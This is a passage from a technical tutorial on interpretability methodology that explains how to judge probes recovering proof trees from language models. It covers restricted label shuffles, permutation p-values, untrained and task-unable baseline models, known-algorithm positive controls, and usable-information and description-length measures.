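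Rewiring produces fewer alternative graphs, because proofs are small. The usual method picks two arrows and exchanges their targets, rejecting any exchange that repeats an existing arrow or creates a loop. The Fiona proof has seven arrows, which form 21 pairs, but only one exchange is allowed. It turns "smart → red" and "green → nice" into "smart → nice" and "green → red". The other five arrows are unchanged, so a perfect reconstruction of the real graph would still score 71% against the rewired one. Rewiring is therefore better suited to larger graphs.

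Other restricted shuffles fail when all the items in a group have the same label. A one-step proof uses one fact and one rule, so shuffling depths within each sentence form changes nothing, even if a group contains thousands of such proofs. Shuffling modes of reasoning within datasets would also change nothing if each mode came from its own dataset. In both cases the real score can't exceed the control score, which means the data can't separate the cue from the structure.

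*Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) describes a related test that keeps the labels fixed and permutes each feature independently within each class. For the attention probe of Hou and colleagues, the test would shuffle each layer's attention values among the useful statements, and separately among the others. Each layer alone would predict the label as well as before, but the values from different layers would no longer come from the same statement. If the score stayed the same, the probe would not need the combination of layers.

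### Position in a chain of thought

Mehrafarin and Konstas used a restricted shuffle alongside a control task they call the origin control, in which all hidden states at the same position in the written reasoning share one random label.

Their within-position control instead takes the real labels, which record whether a copied state leads to the right answer, and shuffles them among the states at each position. Each position keeps its exact success rate, but which question succeeds there becomes random. The averages over 25 tasks are:

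| Model | Real AUROC | Origin control | Within-position control | Selectivity against the within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 | 0.263 |

The origin control measures how well a probe can identify positions, and the within-position control measures how much a probe gains by predicting each position's success rate. The second control's score of 0.552 is only slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so position explains little of the real score. Selectivity against this control was positive for all 50 probes, though only barely (0.042) for the Qwen probe on causal judgement.

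The within-position control also works when a probe is tested on a new task. The origin control can't serve as a baseline there because its random labels have no relation to those of another task. Success rates by position could carry over, but they hardly did. Control probes scored 0.518 on other tasks for LLaMA and 0.507 for Qwen, and the real probes scored 0.145 and 0.123 higher on average.

The label here is whether a copied state works, which doesn't directly concern proofs, but the same design would suit a probe for node depth. Shuffling depths among statements at the same position in the theory would show whether the probe had learned anything beyond sentence order.

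### H-Probes and the order of the output

*H-Probes* (Dawes, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared its probes with a plain shuffle of the labels. Its main task shows how closely position can match the structure that a probe is supposed to find. A model receives a drawing of a binary tree with 3 or 7 nodes, numbered at random, and has to print the shortest path from one node to another. In half of the examples, the path must pass through a third node. The probes read the hidden states at the node numbers in the printed path.

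To limit overfitting, Dawes and colleagues reduce each hidden state to its coordinates along the ten directions in which the states vary most. The depth probe is a weighted sum of these ten numbers. The distance probe multiplies them by a matrix **B** with two to five rows. It predicts the number of tree edges between nodes with reduced states **x** and **y** as the straight-line distance ‖**Bx** − **By**‖. Dawes and colleagues train on half of the 1,000 examples and test on the other half. For the baseline, they shuffle the nodes of the true tree and evaluate the same probe.

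The probes beat this baseline, most clearly in layers 25 to 35 of the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. The table gives each model's results at its best layer, with five rows in **B**:

| Model | Paths exactly right | Mean squared error, distance | Correlation, depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, 1.5B | 22.7% | 1.23 | 0.39 |
| Reasoning, 7B | 70.5% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Reasoning, 14B | 88.5% | 0.40 | 0.37 |
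| Chat, 1.8B | 2.5% | 1.30 | 0.21 |
| Chat, 7B | 7.1% | 1.34 | 0.30 |
| Chat, 14B | 17.9% | 1.25 | 0.34 |

For direct paths, token positions could be a simpler explanation of the distance results. Suppose the root is 5, with children 0 and 3, and the path runs from 6, a child of 0, to 4, a child of 3. The correct output is 6 0 5 3 4. Nodes 0 and 3 are two edges apart in the tree and two places apart in the output. The two distances match for any pair of nodes on the path, because every part of a shortest path is itself a shortest path. A probe that could read token positions would therefore get every distance right without any representation of the tree. Shuffling the nodes also breaks this match, so such a probe would beat the baseline.

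Position in the output would also account for two other findings by Dawes and colleagues. The probes did better on examples that the model answered correctly. A wrong answer is often not a shortest path, and positions in the output then no longer give distances. Dawes and colleagues instead take this finding as a hint that the structure matters for the task. The distance probe also transferred well to trees of depth 3 and 4, which position would explain because counting places works equally well on deeper trees. The depth probe transferred less well, with its correlation dropping to between 0.2 and 0.3.

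This doesn't prove that the probes read position. A restricted shuffle can't decide the matter for direct paths, because all pairs the same number of places apart have the same distance. Paths through a third node could, since the model sometimes has to double back. Two mentions of the same node may then be four places apart in the output and zero edges apart in the tree. Scoring the distance probe on such pairs alone would separate the two explanations. (Dawes and colleagues also report interventions on the model, which are a different kind of evidence.)

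The next experiment used GSM8K, with 400 written solutions from each of the two 14B models. A language model judged which earlier steps each step depended on, and the probes used hidden states averaged over each step. On correctly solved problems, the best correlations were 0.29 for distance and 0.49 for depth in the reasoning model, and 0.26 and 0.52 in the chat model.

Dawes and colleagues report that these scores are above the shuffled baselines, but they plot the baselines without giving their values, so the exact margins are unclear. They also acknowledge that they picked the best layers without held-out data, which can inflate the scores.

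Position is a likely cue here too. A step can depend only on earlier steps, so depth tends to rise as the solution goes on. Dawes and colleagues suggest that the chat model's depth is easier to recover because its solutions are shorter and more of its steps build on the previous one. Shuffling depths among steps with the same number, such as all third steps, would show how much of the 0.49 depends on more than step number.

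### From shuffled scores to a p-value

A permutation test turns the comparison into a p-value, the chance of a score at least as high as the real one if the inputs and labels were independent. *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests* (2017) states this independence as the null hypothesis. If k of B random permutations score at least as high as the real labels, then

p = (1 + k) / (1 + B)

Adding one to the numerator and denominator counts the real labelling as one of the possible permutations. Otherwise, p would be 0 whenever no permutation matched the real score, which is too strong a claim for a finite number of permutations. The smallest possible p is about 0.001 with 1,000 permutations and 0.05 with 19.

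With a tiny dataset, you can list every permutation of the labels. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026) then defines p as the share of all M labellings that score at least as high as the real one, so p can't be smaller than 1/M. The five depths in the "If" example (0, 0, 1, 1 and 2) can be arranged in 30 ways. The "If" probe gets four or more right in 3 of them, so p = 0.10, and the perfect probe gets all five right in one, so p = 0.03. The restricted shuffle allows 3 arrangements. The "If" probe then has p = 1, as it should, but even the perfect probe can't get a p below 0.33, so a restricted test needs many more problems than a plain one.

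A probe can have a low p-value and still recover very little. With 10,000 independent test items and two equally common labels, an accuracy of 52% is four standard deviations above chance, but it would be useless for rebuilding a proof.

### Why questions about one theory belong together

A permutation test is valid only if, under the null hypothesis, the permuted labellings were as likely as the real one. Shuffling labels across individual questions violates this condition when several questions share a theory, as in ProofWriter's deepest set, where about 20 questions share each theory.

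Suppose a probe that has learned nothing predicts whether a theory allows deep proofs, and the test set has 50 theories with 20 questions each. All questions about a theory have the same label, and the probe makes the same guess for all of them, so it has 50 independent chances to be right rather than 1,000. An accuracy of 58% means 29 right guesses out of 50, and a probe that guesses at random does at least that well about 16% of the time. A test that shuffled the labels of the 1,000 questions individually would give a probability below one in a million.

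The solution is to permute labels in independent units, here by moving all the labels of a theory together. Mehrafarin and Konstas did something similar when they tested whether probes transfer better between tasks of the same reasoning type. Each task appears in many of their 600 pairwise scores, so they shuffled the reasoning types among the 25 tasks. None of 100,000 shuffles produced a difference as large as the real one (0.71 against 0.65 for LLaMA).

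When labels vary within a theory, one option is to exchange the label names. *Same Evidence, Different Target* draws one random exchange of the four label names for each scenario and applies it to every item in that scenario, so items that shared a label still do. For proofs, one could relabel all depth-0 statements of a theory as depth 2, all depth-1 statements as depth 0, and so on. Shuffling labels among the statements within each theory can also be valid. *Discriminative calibration* (2023), a paper on using classifiers to check statistical computations, proves this for its own batches of related examples and shows that shuffling across batches gives misleading p-values.

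Moving labels together can also expose a leak between training and test data. Zhong and colleagues leave the question out of the input, so if "Erin is rough" appears in the proofs of two questions about the same theory, the probe gets identical hidden states for both, often with the same gold depth. A random split of questions could put one copy in the training data and the other in the test data, and a probe could score well by memorizing. Shuffling every label separately would hide this, because the two copies would usually get different depths and the probe's score on the shuffled labels would fall to chance. If both copies kept the same shuffled depth, a memorizing probe would score above chance on the shuffled labels too.

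## Untrained, unable and fully understood models as reference points

Another way to judge a probe's score is to keep the labels correct and change the model. If the probe reads something the model computed, it should score low on a model that never learned the task and high on one that researchers already know solves it step by step.

### What random weights pass on

An untrained-model baseline applies the same probe to a model with the same architecture but random weights. This model has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the input. It assigns each distinct token a random vector, and "cold" gets the same vector every time it occurs. With hundreds of entries, these vectors are easy to tell apart. Each layer adds its output to the token's vector, so much of the original remains in the final layer. Attention mixes in information from other tokens, and the model's handling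 of word order adds some information about position. A probe on the untrained model's hidden states can therefore still identify words and, to some extent, their neighbours.

The attention weights of an untrained model should contain much less information about the text. An attention head computes a score for each earlier token and converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, so equal scores give equal weights. The model's small random parameters produce nearly equal scores, so each head should spread its attention almost evenly. For the Erin problem, F1, F2 and R1 would then get about the same attention value at every layer, and a probe couldn't be used to identify which of them the proof uses.

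That is an inference from how attention works, and it holds better for some models than for others. Models are commonly initialised with random weights that have a standard deviation of 0.02. By a rough calculation, this would give the first-layer attention scores in the smallest GPT-2 a standard deviation of about 0.3. Single attention weights would typically be within about a third of the uniform value, and averaging over the 12 heads would reduce the spread to about 9%. LLaMA's hidden states have more than five times as many dimensions, which raises the standard deviation of the scores to about 1.6. A single untrained head could then easily give one token five times the weight of another, and only averaging over heads and tokens would even out such differences.

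The untrained baseline is therefore demanding for probes of hidden states and probably lenient for probes of attention.

### How well random networks can score

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, gave an early demonstration of how demanding it can be. (They credit Conneau and colleagues with using random networks as a baseline for sentence representations earlier that year.) They studied LSTMs, a kind of network that reads a sentence one word at a time. Their probe, a small neural network, predicted each word's part of speech or its supertag, one of 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. The table gives the accuracy of the best layer, next to a lookup table that stores the most common tag for each word:

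| Task | Share of the probe's training data | Lookup table | Untrained network | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6% | 90.6% | 96.1% |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8% | 79.5% | 94.8% |
| Supertag | 100% | 71.6% | 85.4% | 93.1% |
| Supertag | 10% | 68.3% | 77.0% | 90.1% |
| Supertag | 1% | 62.3% | 62.0% | 83.9% |

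When the probe was trained on all the data, the untrained network came within 3 points of the best trained one on parts of speech and within 8 on supertags. It beat the lookup table by 14 points on supertags, so the probe was using more than the word's identity. With 1% of the data, this advantage disappeared.

Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was identifying neighbouring words and memorizing which combinations go with which tags. To check this, they trained probes to take one word's hidden state and name a word a few places away. Probes on the untrained networks did this better than probes on any trained network. Training had improved how the networks represented grammar, but they kept less information about the exact words.

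For proofs, the gap in probe scores between a trained and an untrained model isn't a clean measure of what training added, because if part of the score comes from exact wording, the untrained model may have an advantage on that part. Reporting the gap for several amounts of probe training data would also help. A large gap with little data suggests that the trained model makes the structure easy to find, which is closer to what researchers want to know than whether a probe can find it with plenty of data.

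Patterns across layers also need to be compared with those in untrained networks. In most of the trained networks, the first layer was better than the second for predicting parts of speech. The untrained networks showed the same pattern, so Zhang and Bowman attributed it to the architecture rather than to training.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, a newer tool that breaks hidden states down into a long list of features, only a few of which are active on any one token. To judge a feature, researchers have a language model describe it and then test how well the description predicts where the feature is active. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models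 with random weights. The descriptions often scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones.

In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random models features at every layer mostly responded to only one or a few. The standard score didn't reflect this difference. The gap between trained and random models was wider at small model sizes, and Heap and colleagues cite earlier studies in which trained models clearly beat random ones, on chess games and with single-layer transformers. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether sparse autoencoders beat random baselines.

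Heap and colleagues compared three versions of an "untrained" Pythia: the model with its weights from before training, one with weights redrawn at random to match the mean and variance of each trained matrix, and one that combined redrawn weights with the trained word vectors. On several measures, the redrawn models were closer to the trained model than the model from before training was. Heap and colleagues also fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, and the descriptions scored near chance, as they should.

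The size of the random weights matters for probes of attention. If a model's weights grow during training, redrawing them randomly at their trained size makes attention less even than drawing them at their initial size, so it can carry more information about the text. If a study describes its baseline only as "randomly initialized", readers can't tell how strong that baseline was.

### Hou and colleagues' scores, recomputed

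Hou and colleagues (2023) used the untrained model as the zero point of their scale. Their study is still the fullest example of this baseline for proof trees, and they published the raw scores needed to check it.

For GPT-2, Hou and colleagues use a task in which the model has to give the k-th smallest number in a list of 16, each a single token. The tree has the k smallest numbers as its leaves and the k-th smallest as its root. The model predicts its answer from the last token, so they keep only the attention from that token and average it over the heads. This leaves 12 values for each number in the list, one per layer.

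For LLaMA, they use the attention between the question and each statement, averaged as the first section described. Their printed formula takes a maximum over the statement's tokens, but the text describes an average, because a maximum can't separate statements that share many words. They also leave out layers whose attention the model can do without, which they found by removing attention from one layer after another as long as accuracy fell by less than 5% in total. On ProofWriter, this removed 13 of the 32 layers for LLaMA with four worked examples in the prompt and 18 for the fine-tuned version, leaving 19 and 14 values per statement.

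Hou and colleagues turn the macro F1 scores of their nearest-neighbour classifiers, one for node selection and one for height, into headroom scores:

headroom = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the same classifier's score on the attention of a randomly initialized model. A headroom score of 0% means no improvement over this baseline, and 100% means a perfect score. For theories of 24 statements, the headroom score is (53.25 − 48.40) / (100 − 48.40) = 9.4% for node selection and (90.51 − 51.77) / (100 − 51.77) = 80.3% for height.

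The table gives the raw scores for LLaMA with four examples on one-step ProofWriter problems, with the headroom recalculated:

| Statements | Node selection, untrained | Node selection, LLaMA | Headroom | Height, untrained | Height, LLaMA | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | – | – | 100 | 100 | undefined |
| 4 | 62.38 | 79.24 | 44.8% | 47.39 | 96.50 | 93.3% |
| 8 | 63.31 | 73.36 | 27.4% | 54.67 | 92.63 | 83.7% |
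| 12 | 51.64 | 64.33 | 26.2% | 49.75 | 88.73 | 77.6% |
| 16 | 49.79 | 58.42 | 17.2% | 44.43 | 87.65 | 77.8% |
| 20 | 47.40 | 53.24 | 11.1% | 48.74 | 89.74 | 80.0% |
| 24 | 48.40 | 53.25 | 9.4% | 51.77 | 90.51 | 80.3% |

On problems with two statements, the untrained model already gets a perfect score for height, so LLaMA's score relative to the remaining headroom is 0/0, which is undefined. Hou and colleagues report it as 100 in their table, which looks like complete success. The entry should be blank, because LLaMA did no better than random weights on these problems.

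That perfect score also shows that random attention can be informative. Something about the two-statement problems, perhaps a fixed order or a difference in length, lets a classifier separate the fact from the rule even when the model is untrained. The untrained scores for node selection with four and eight statements, 62% and 63%, are also well above the 50% expected from guessing. From 12 statements upward they are close to 50%, as they would be if attention carried almost no information.

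The high headroom for height is weaker evidence than it looks, because the untrained baseline doesn't test for the "If" cue that separates facts from rules in one-step proofs. A trained model's attention can respond to that word even if random attention doesn't. Replacing each question with one from another problem would test for the cue, because "If" would still mark the rules but the question would no longer match the proof. If the height score stayed near 90%, the attention was probably separating facts from rules regardless of the proof.

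The same weakness affects the results on ARC, a set of school science questions for which Hou and colleagues used about 1,000 annotated trees. For one-step trees, node selection scored 98.77% with the trained model and 51.21% with the untrained one, so the trained model closed 97.5% of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect score. Yet LLaMA answered only 56.3% of these questions correctly. The useful statements may simply be on the same topic as the question. A trained model's attention is likely to link related words, which an untrained model can't do because it hasn't learned which words are related.

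Hou and colleagues also correlated both headroom scores with the accuracy of four-shot LLaMA across 2,048 random samples of 64 to 128 ProofWriter problems each. The correlation with accuracy was 0.71 for the height score and 0.27 for the node selection score. They take this as a sign that the model is more likely to be right when its attention reveals the reasoning steps. However, theory size could produce the same correlation. As theories grew from 2 to 24 statements, accuracy on one-step problems fell from 94.8% to 86.1% and the raw height score fell from 100% to about 90%, so samples with more small theories would score higher on both. Repeating the analysis on theories of a single size would remove the effect of theory size.

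### What a headroom score hides

*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) uses a score of the same form, called probe error reduction. It is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's error to the control's error. This equals the headroom formula if error means 1 minus the score. The control is a probe trained on shuffled labels, with results averaged over ten shuffles, so a score of 40% means something different in the two studies.

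One study trained probes to predict the coordinates of cities and countries from language models' representations of their names. For cities, the probes reduced error by 36% to 67%, but their predictions were still off by about 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres on average. A probe can remove much of the error of one that has learned nothing just by getting the continent right.

Two results can also have the same headroom score but different gains. In Hou and colleagues' GPT-2 results, the height score for the second-smallest number is 78.72 for the pretrained model and 73.18 for the untrained one, a gain of 5.5 points. The node selection score for the fourth-smallest number is 58.32 for the pretrained model and 47.42 for the untrained one, a gain of 10.9 points. Both have a headroom score of 20.7%.

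If the baseline is high, small errors in it matter a lot. A score of 97% has a headroom of 40% over a baseline of 95%, but only 25% over a baseline of 96%. A single random initialization could easily shift the baseline by that much, so it is worth averaging over several. (Hou and colleagues used one seed throughout and say that other seeds gave roughly the same results.)

The score is negative whenever the model does worse than the baseline, although Hou and colleagues write that it ranges from 0 to 1. On height for the seventh-smallest number, the pretrained GPT-2 scored 51.11 and the untrained one 51.75. This gives a headroom score of −1.3%, which their table reports as "< 1".

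Two other entries for GPT-2 don't match the raw scores. For the pretrained model's height score at k = 5, the table lists 13.81, but the raw scores give 1.4%, possibly because of a misplaced decimal point. For the fine-tuned model at k = 7, the table lists 91.56, but the raw scores give 94.9%. Neither error changes the study's conclusions, but readers can find such errors only because the appendix includes the raw scores.

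### Models that can't do the task

An untrained model can't find proofs, but it also hasn't learned which numbers are large, which words are related or that "If" opens a rule. A model that has learned language but fails the task is a closer comparison for a model that can do the task, because both have this general knowledge.

Hou and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment contains such a model, although they don't use it as a baseline. Pretrained GPT-2 got 0% of the answers right on the number task. After fine-tuning, with a separate model for each k, accuracy was 99.4% for the second-smallest number and 91.3% for the eighth-smallest. The table recalculates the fine-tuned model's headroom over both reference points:

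| Probe target | Untrained | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Headroom over untrained | Headroom over pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node selection, k = 2 | 48.60 | 51.61 | 96.77 | 93.7% | 93.3% |
| Node selection, k = 8 | 49.74 | 60.95 | 89.31 | 78.7% | 72.6% |
| Height, k = 8 | 50.54 | 51.07 | 97.00 | 93.9% | 93.9% |

Selecting nodes for k = 8 means separating the smaller half of the list from the larger half. Pretrained GPT-2 can't do the task, but it already achieves 22.3% of the possible improvement over the untrained model here. Hou and colleagues found that one of its upper layers gives slightly more attention to the largest number, so it seems to have some general sensitivity to size. With the untrained model as the baseline, this sensitivity is counted as part of the fine-tuned model's reasoning. Using the pretrained model as the baseline removes that contribution, and most of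 the fine-tuned model's score remains.

The pretrained model scores no better than the untrained one on height, so practically all of the gain comes from fine-tuning. But the root of the tree is also the answer. The fine-tuned model has to output that number and probably attends to it in order to copy it. A high height score may therefore show that attention locates the answer, which is little evidence of the steps that led to it.

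Unable models are also imperfect baselines. The number task's input doesn't specify which number to produce, so GPT-2's 0% may reflect ignorance of the task more than an inability to rank numbers. A model can also fail after doing part of the work. When Hou and colleagues made the task harder, with 64 numbers and k up to 32, the fine-tuned models' accuracy fell from nearly 100% to around 15%. The headroom for node selection stayed above 30%, while the headroom for height dropped to zero at around k = 20. They conclude that the models could still roughly find the k smallest numbers but could no longer pick the right one among them. If so, using a failing model as the baseline would subtract some real structure, and the gain over an unable model is better treated as a conservative estimate of the structure that came with the ability.

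LLaMA allowed a closer comparison, because the same weights succeed or fail on ProofWriter depending on the prompt. On problems of depth 0, accuracy was 50.1% with no examples, 81.7% with four and 54.3% with eight. The questions are true-or-false, so LLaMA was at or near chance with zero and eight examples. Hou and colleagues probed only the four-example version and the fine-tuned model. Probing the zero-example version would show how much of the headroom of 57.2% for node selection at depth 0 is associated with being able to answer. If attention only links the question to the sentence that repeats its words, the score should hardly drop.

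Zhong and colleagues list no untrained model among their baselines. This gap is important because they probe hidden states, where an untrained baseline is hardest to beat. Filling it would only require running a randomly initialized Qwen3 on the same inputs and retraining the small probes. The result would show how much of the score, and of its rise through the early layers, comes from mixing the node's words with those of the theory.

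An untrained Qwen3 would probably not show whether verbatim repetition explains an apparent recovery of a proof tree. Recognizing a repeated sentence requires matching tokens with their earlier copies, which transformers learn to do in training. A model with random weights may therefore lack this skill, while a trained model may have it even if it can't deduce anything. Testing for this cue requires a trained model that performs at chance on ProofWriter.

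A small model from the same family might serve as a reference point. As Qwen3-0.6B writes out its reasoning, the edge F1 of the graph recovered from its hidden states stays low and nearly flat. For the models with 4 billion parameters or more, it starts higher and rises. But smaller models' hidden states also have fewer dimensions for a probe to use, so part of the gap may be unrelated to reasoning.

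Zhong and colleagues also made a comparison within one model, dividing Qwen3-14B's ProofWriter problems by whether its final answer was right. Before the model had written anything, edge F1 for the graph that the probes recovered from the theory and the node texts was similar for both groups. The groups diverged only as the model wrote. The initial score therefore hardly distinguishes success from failure, though the early graph could still be relevant, because the model may go wrong later.

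### Models whose algorithm is known

A low score can also mean either that the model doesn't contain the structure or that the probe missed it. Fine-tuned LLaMA answered every one-step ProofWriter question correctly, yet its headroom for node selection in theories of 24 statements was only 17.3%. The model may have found a shortcut, but it is at least as likely that averaging the attention over heads and tokens blurred the signal.

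Researchers need a positive control, a model that is known to contain the structure they are looking for. A good candidate is the transformer that Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained to find paths in trees, described in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*. It has six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. The input lists the edges of a 16-node tree in shuffled order, followed by a goal and the root, and the model has to output the path from the root to the goal. On 15,000 new trees, it got 99.7% of the paths exactly right.

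Suppose the tree contains the path 7 → 2 → 9 → 4, with 7 as the root and 4 as the goal. According to Brinkmann and colleagues' analysis, the model finds the first step like this:

1. In layer 1, the model copies each edge's starting node into the hidden state of its end node. The token for 4 now also records that 4 comes from 9. The model also copies the goal, 4, to the last token of the input.
2. In layer 2, attention from the last token looks for the edge that ends in 4 and copies its starting node, 9.
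3. In layer 3, it looks for the edge that ends in 9 and copies 2.
4. The model outputs 2, the node that follows the root on the way to the goal.

This is backward chaining, which the short program in the first section used on the Erin problem. The model climbs one level per layer, so it can cover five edges this way. For longer paths, it also chains backward from other nodes at other token positions and merges the pieces. If that isn't enough, it uses a heuristic that checks whether the children of the current node are leaves.

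Brinkmann and colleagues trained linear probes to check the copying in layer 1:

| Where the probe reads | What it predicts | F1 before layer 1 | F1 after layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End node of an edge | The whole edge | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Starting node of an edge | The whole edge | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Nodes of the path | The goal | 0.03 | 1.00 |

The probe at the starting node is a useful negative control. The starting node comes first in each pair, and this kind of transformer can't attend to later tokens, so the hidden state at the starting node can't contain the node that follows. A high score there would have meant that the probe was getting the answer from somewhere else.

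Brinkmann and colleagues supplemented their probes by swapping attention outputs between trees. If layer 3 writes the node two edges above the goal, its attention output should be interchangeable between any two trees that share that node. Swaps of this kind for each layer recovered close to 100% of the model's performance on paths of up to five edges, but on longer paths the swaps in the last two layers did not work. The algorithm was inferred from the trained model rather than built in, so the model is a well-supported positive control for short paths and a weaker one for long paths.

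A researcher could run a proof-tree probe on this model before trusting such a probe on LLaMA or Qwen3. Hou and colleagues' method should do well on short paths, because the last token attends to one edge of the path after another. Attention should therefore show which edges belong to the path, and the layer should show their order. On longer paths, the method should miss part of the structure, because it reads only the last token and some of the computation happens at other tokens. If the method failed on short paths too, a researcher could conclude very little from a low score on LLaMA.

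Passing the test would not guarantee that a probe works on large models. The small model has one head per layer, so averaging over heads loses nothing, but in LLaMA it combines 32 heads that may do different things. Finding paths in an edge list is also simpler than deduction from English rules, where a conclusion can need several premises. Zhang, Li and colleagues constructed BERT weights that perform one step of deduction per layer. That model would be a closer match to proof problems, and its algorithm is also known by design.

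A positive control also can't show that a probe finds nothing when there is nothing to find. To test this, one could train the same small transformer on the same edge lists, but for a task that needs no path, such as repeating the goal. This model would learn to read the input without having to climb the tree. If a probe found the path in this model too, its success on the path-finding model would no longer be evidence of backward chaining.

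## Deciding whether a recovery score is surprising

A probe that rebuilds 62% of proofs exactly may score far above an untrained model but only slightly above a predictor that reads the text. Information theory explains why a score can be surprising only relative to a baseline.

### The text already contains the whole proof

As the first section argued, a model's activations can't hold more information about a proof than the text does. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proved this limit for any label. Let H(y) be the uncertainty about a label y, in bits, and H(y | x) the uncertainty that remains once x is known. The mutual information between x and y is the difference:

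I(x; y) = H(y) − H(y | x)

Processing x can't increase its mutual information with y. If no two texts give a model the same activations h, then h determines x, so processing doesn't lose any information about y either, and I(h; y) = I(x; y).

For a theory and a question with only one proof, H(y | x) = 0. An unrestricted text-only baseline therefore reaches 100%, and so does an unrestricted probe on any model whose activations preserve the text, including one with random weights. (The theorem covers complete activations. The few averaged attention weights that Hou and colleagues keep for each statement can't reproduce the text, so they may hold less information about the proof, but never more.)

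Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language and nothing about the model. They also found that a real probe on BERT can do only slightly better than one on fixed word vectors, which ignore context. For English parts of speech, the probe on fixed vectors reduced uncertainty from 3.61 bits to 0.39, and the probe on BERT reduced it to 0.23. In six of their eleven languages, BERT did slightly worse than the fixed vectors. The probes must have missed some of the information in BERT's activations, because those activations also identify the word and so contain at least as much information as its fixed vector.

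That failure suggests we should instead ask how easily a predictor can extract the proof. A recovery score is surprising if no predictor in a stated class of low-compute predictors can reach it from the text.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this precise. They fix a family V of allowed predictors, such as all weighted sums. The uncertainty Hᵥ(y | x) is the lowest average value of −log₂ q(y | x) that any predictor q in V can reach, where q(y | x) is the probability it gives to the right label. The usable information is

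Iᵥ(x → y) = Hᵥ(y) − Hᵥ(y | x)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a restricted V, computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains the same information as the plain text but is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it.

The Erin problem gives a smaller example. Suppose one of Erin and Gary is cold and the other is green, and the question asks whether one of them is white. The rule about green people, R4, belongs to the proof only if the question names the green person:

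| Who is green | Who the question names | Is R4 in the proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Gary | Erin | No |
| Gary | Gary | Yes |
| Erin | Erin | Yes |
| Erin | Gary | No |

If the four versions are equally common, the uncertainty about R4 is 1 bit. Suppose a predictor gets two yes-or-no features, whether Erin is green and whether the question names Erin. Neither feature helps alone, and a weighted sum can't express that they match. Its best prediction is 50% for each answer, so the features have 0 bits of usable information for this family. If a model compares the names and stores the result as one number in a hidden state, a weighted sum can read off the answer, and the usable information is 1 bit. The model has added no information, but it has made the existing information usable by a weighted sum. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the same measure to test datasets, likewise notes that a feature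 can only make existing information more usable.

Even so, the extra bit doesn't show that the model learned to compare names. A layer of random weights followed by a simple non-linear step usually also lets a weighted sum detect such a match. Comparing activations with text features therefore also requires a test on an untrained model.

The choice of V can also lower a recovery score. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation can hold a lot of information about a label in a form too non-linear for the predictor to use. A weighted sum then scores low because of that form, even though the information is there.

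*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a version of the measure for single problems, which compares the probability that a predictor assigns to the right answer with and without the input. If a probe assigns the right proof a probability of 20% with the activations and 40% without them, the value is log₂(0.2/0.4) = −1 bit. Sorting problems by this value shows where the activations help the probe and where they make its predictions worse.

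### What the activations add to a baseline

Most studies subtract the baseline's score from the probe's. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can go wrong, using a hypothetical representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word alone doesn't determine it. Most words are unambiguous, so a probe on this representation would score below a simple lookup by word. The difference would be negative even though the representation contains exactly the information the lookup lacks.

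Their alternative is to give the probe both inputs. With B for the baseline's features and [B; h] for the two lists of numbers joined together, the two methods compute

- subtraction: score(h) − score(B)
- conditional probing: score([B; h]) − score([B; 0])

The zeros in the last term replace the activations. If the score is the average log₂ probability of the right answer, conditional probing estimates Hᵥ(y | B) − Hᵥ(y | B, h), the usable information the activations add to the baseline.

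The method changed how Hewitt and colleagues interpreted the layers of ELMo, the 2018 model from the work on control tasks. When they subtracted the input layer's score, they got 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech for the first layer above it and 0.16 for the second. When they conditioned on the input layer instead, they got 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent decline between the two layers was therefore a loss of information about the word itself.

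Conditioning on text features at every layer would show whether the decline that Zhong and colleagues found after layer 25 of Qwen3-14B has a similar cause.

When the method is applied to proofs, using the raw words as B may understate how much the text reveals about the proof, because a weighted sum over [B; h] can't represent interactions between a text feature and an activation. It is better to train the text baseline separately, on other theories, and use its predictions as B. If the baseline has been trained on the same theories, B will look more reliable in training than it will be on new problems, and the probe will learn to give it too much weight.

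Removing cues from the hidden states can also delete part of the proof. Conditional probing avoids this problem because it leaves the hidden states unchanged and measures only what they add to B's predictions.

### Description length and bounds for graphs

Usable information depends on how well the best predictor in a family does, regardless of how much data it takes to find that predictor. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, also account for the amount of data needed. They imagine a sender who knows the labels and a receiver who has only the activations, and compute how many bits the sender needs to transmit the labels.

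In their online code, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block of t₁ labels, with K possible values each, costs t₁ log₂ K bits. Sender and receiver then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block | its activations, probe trained on all earlier blocks)

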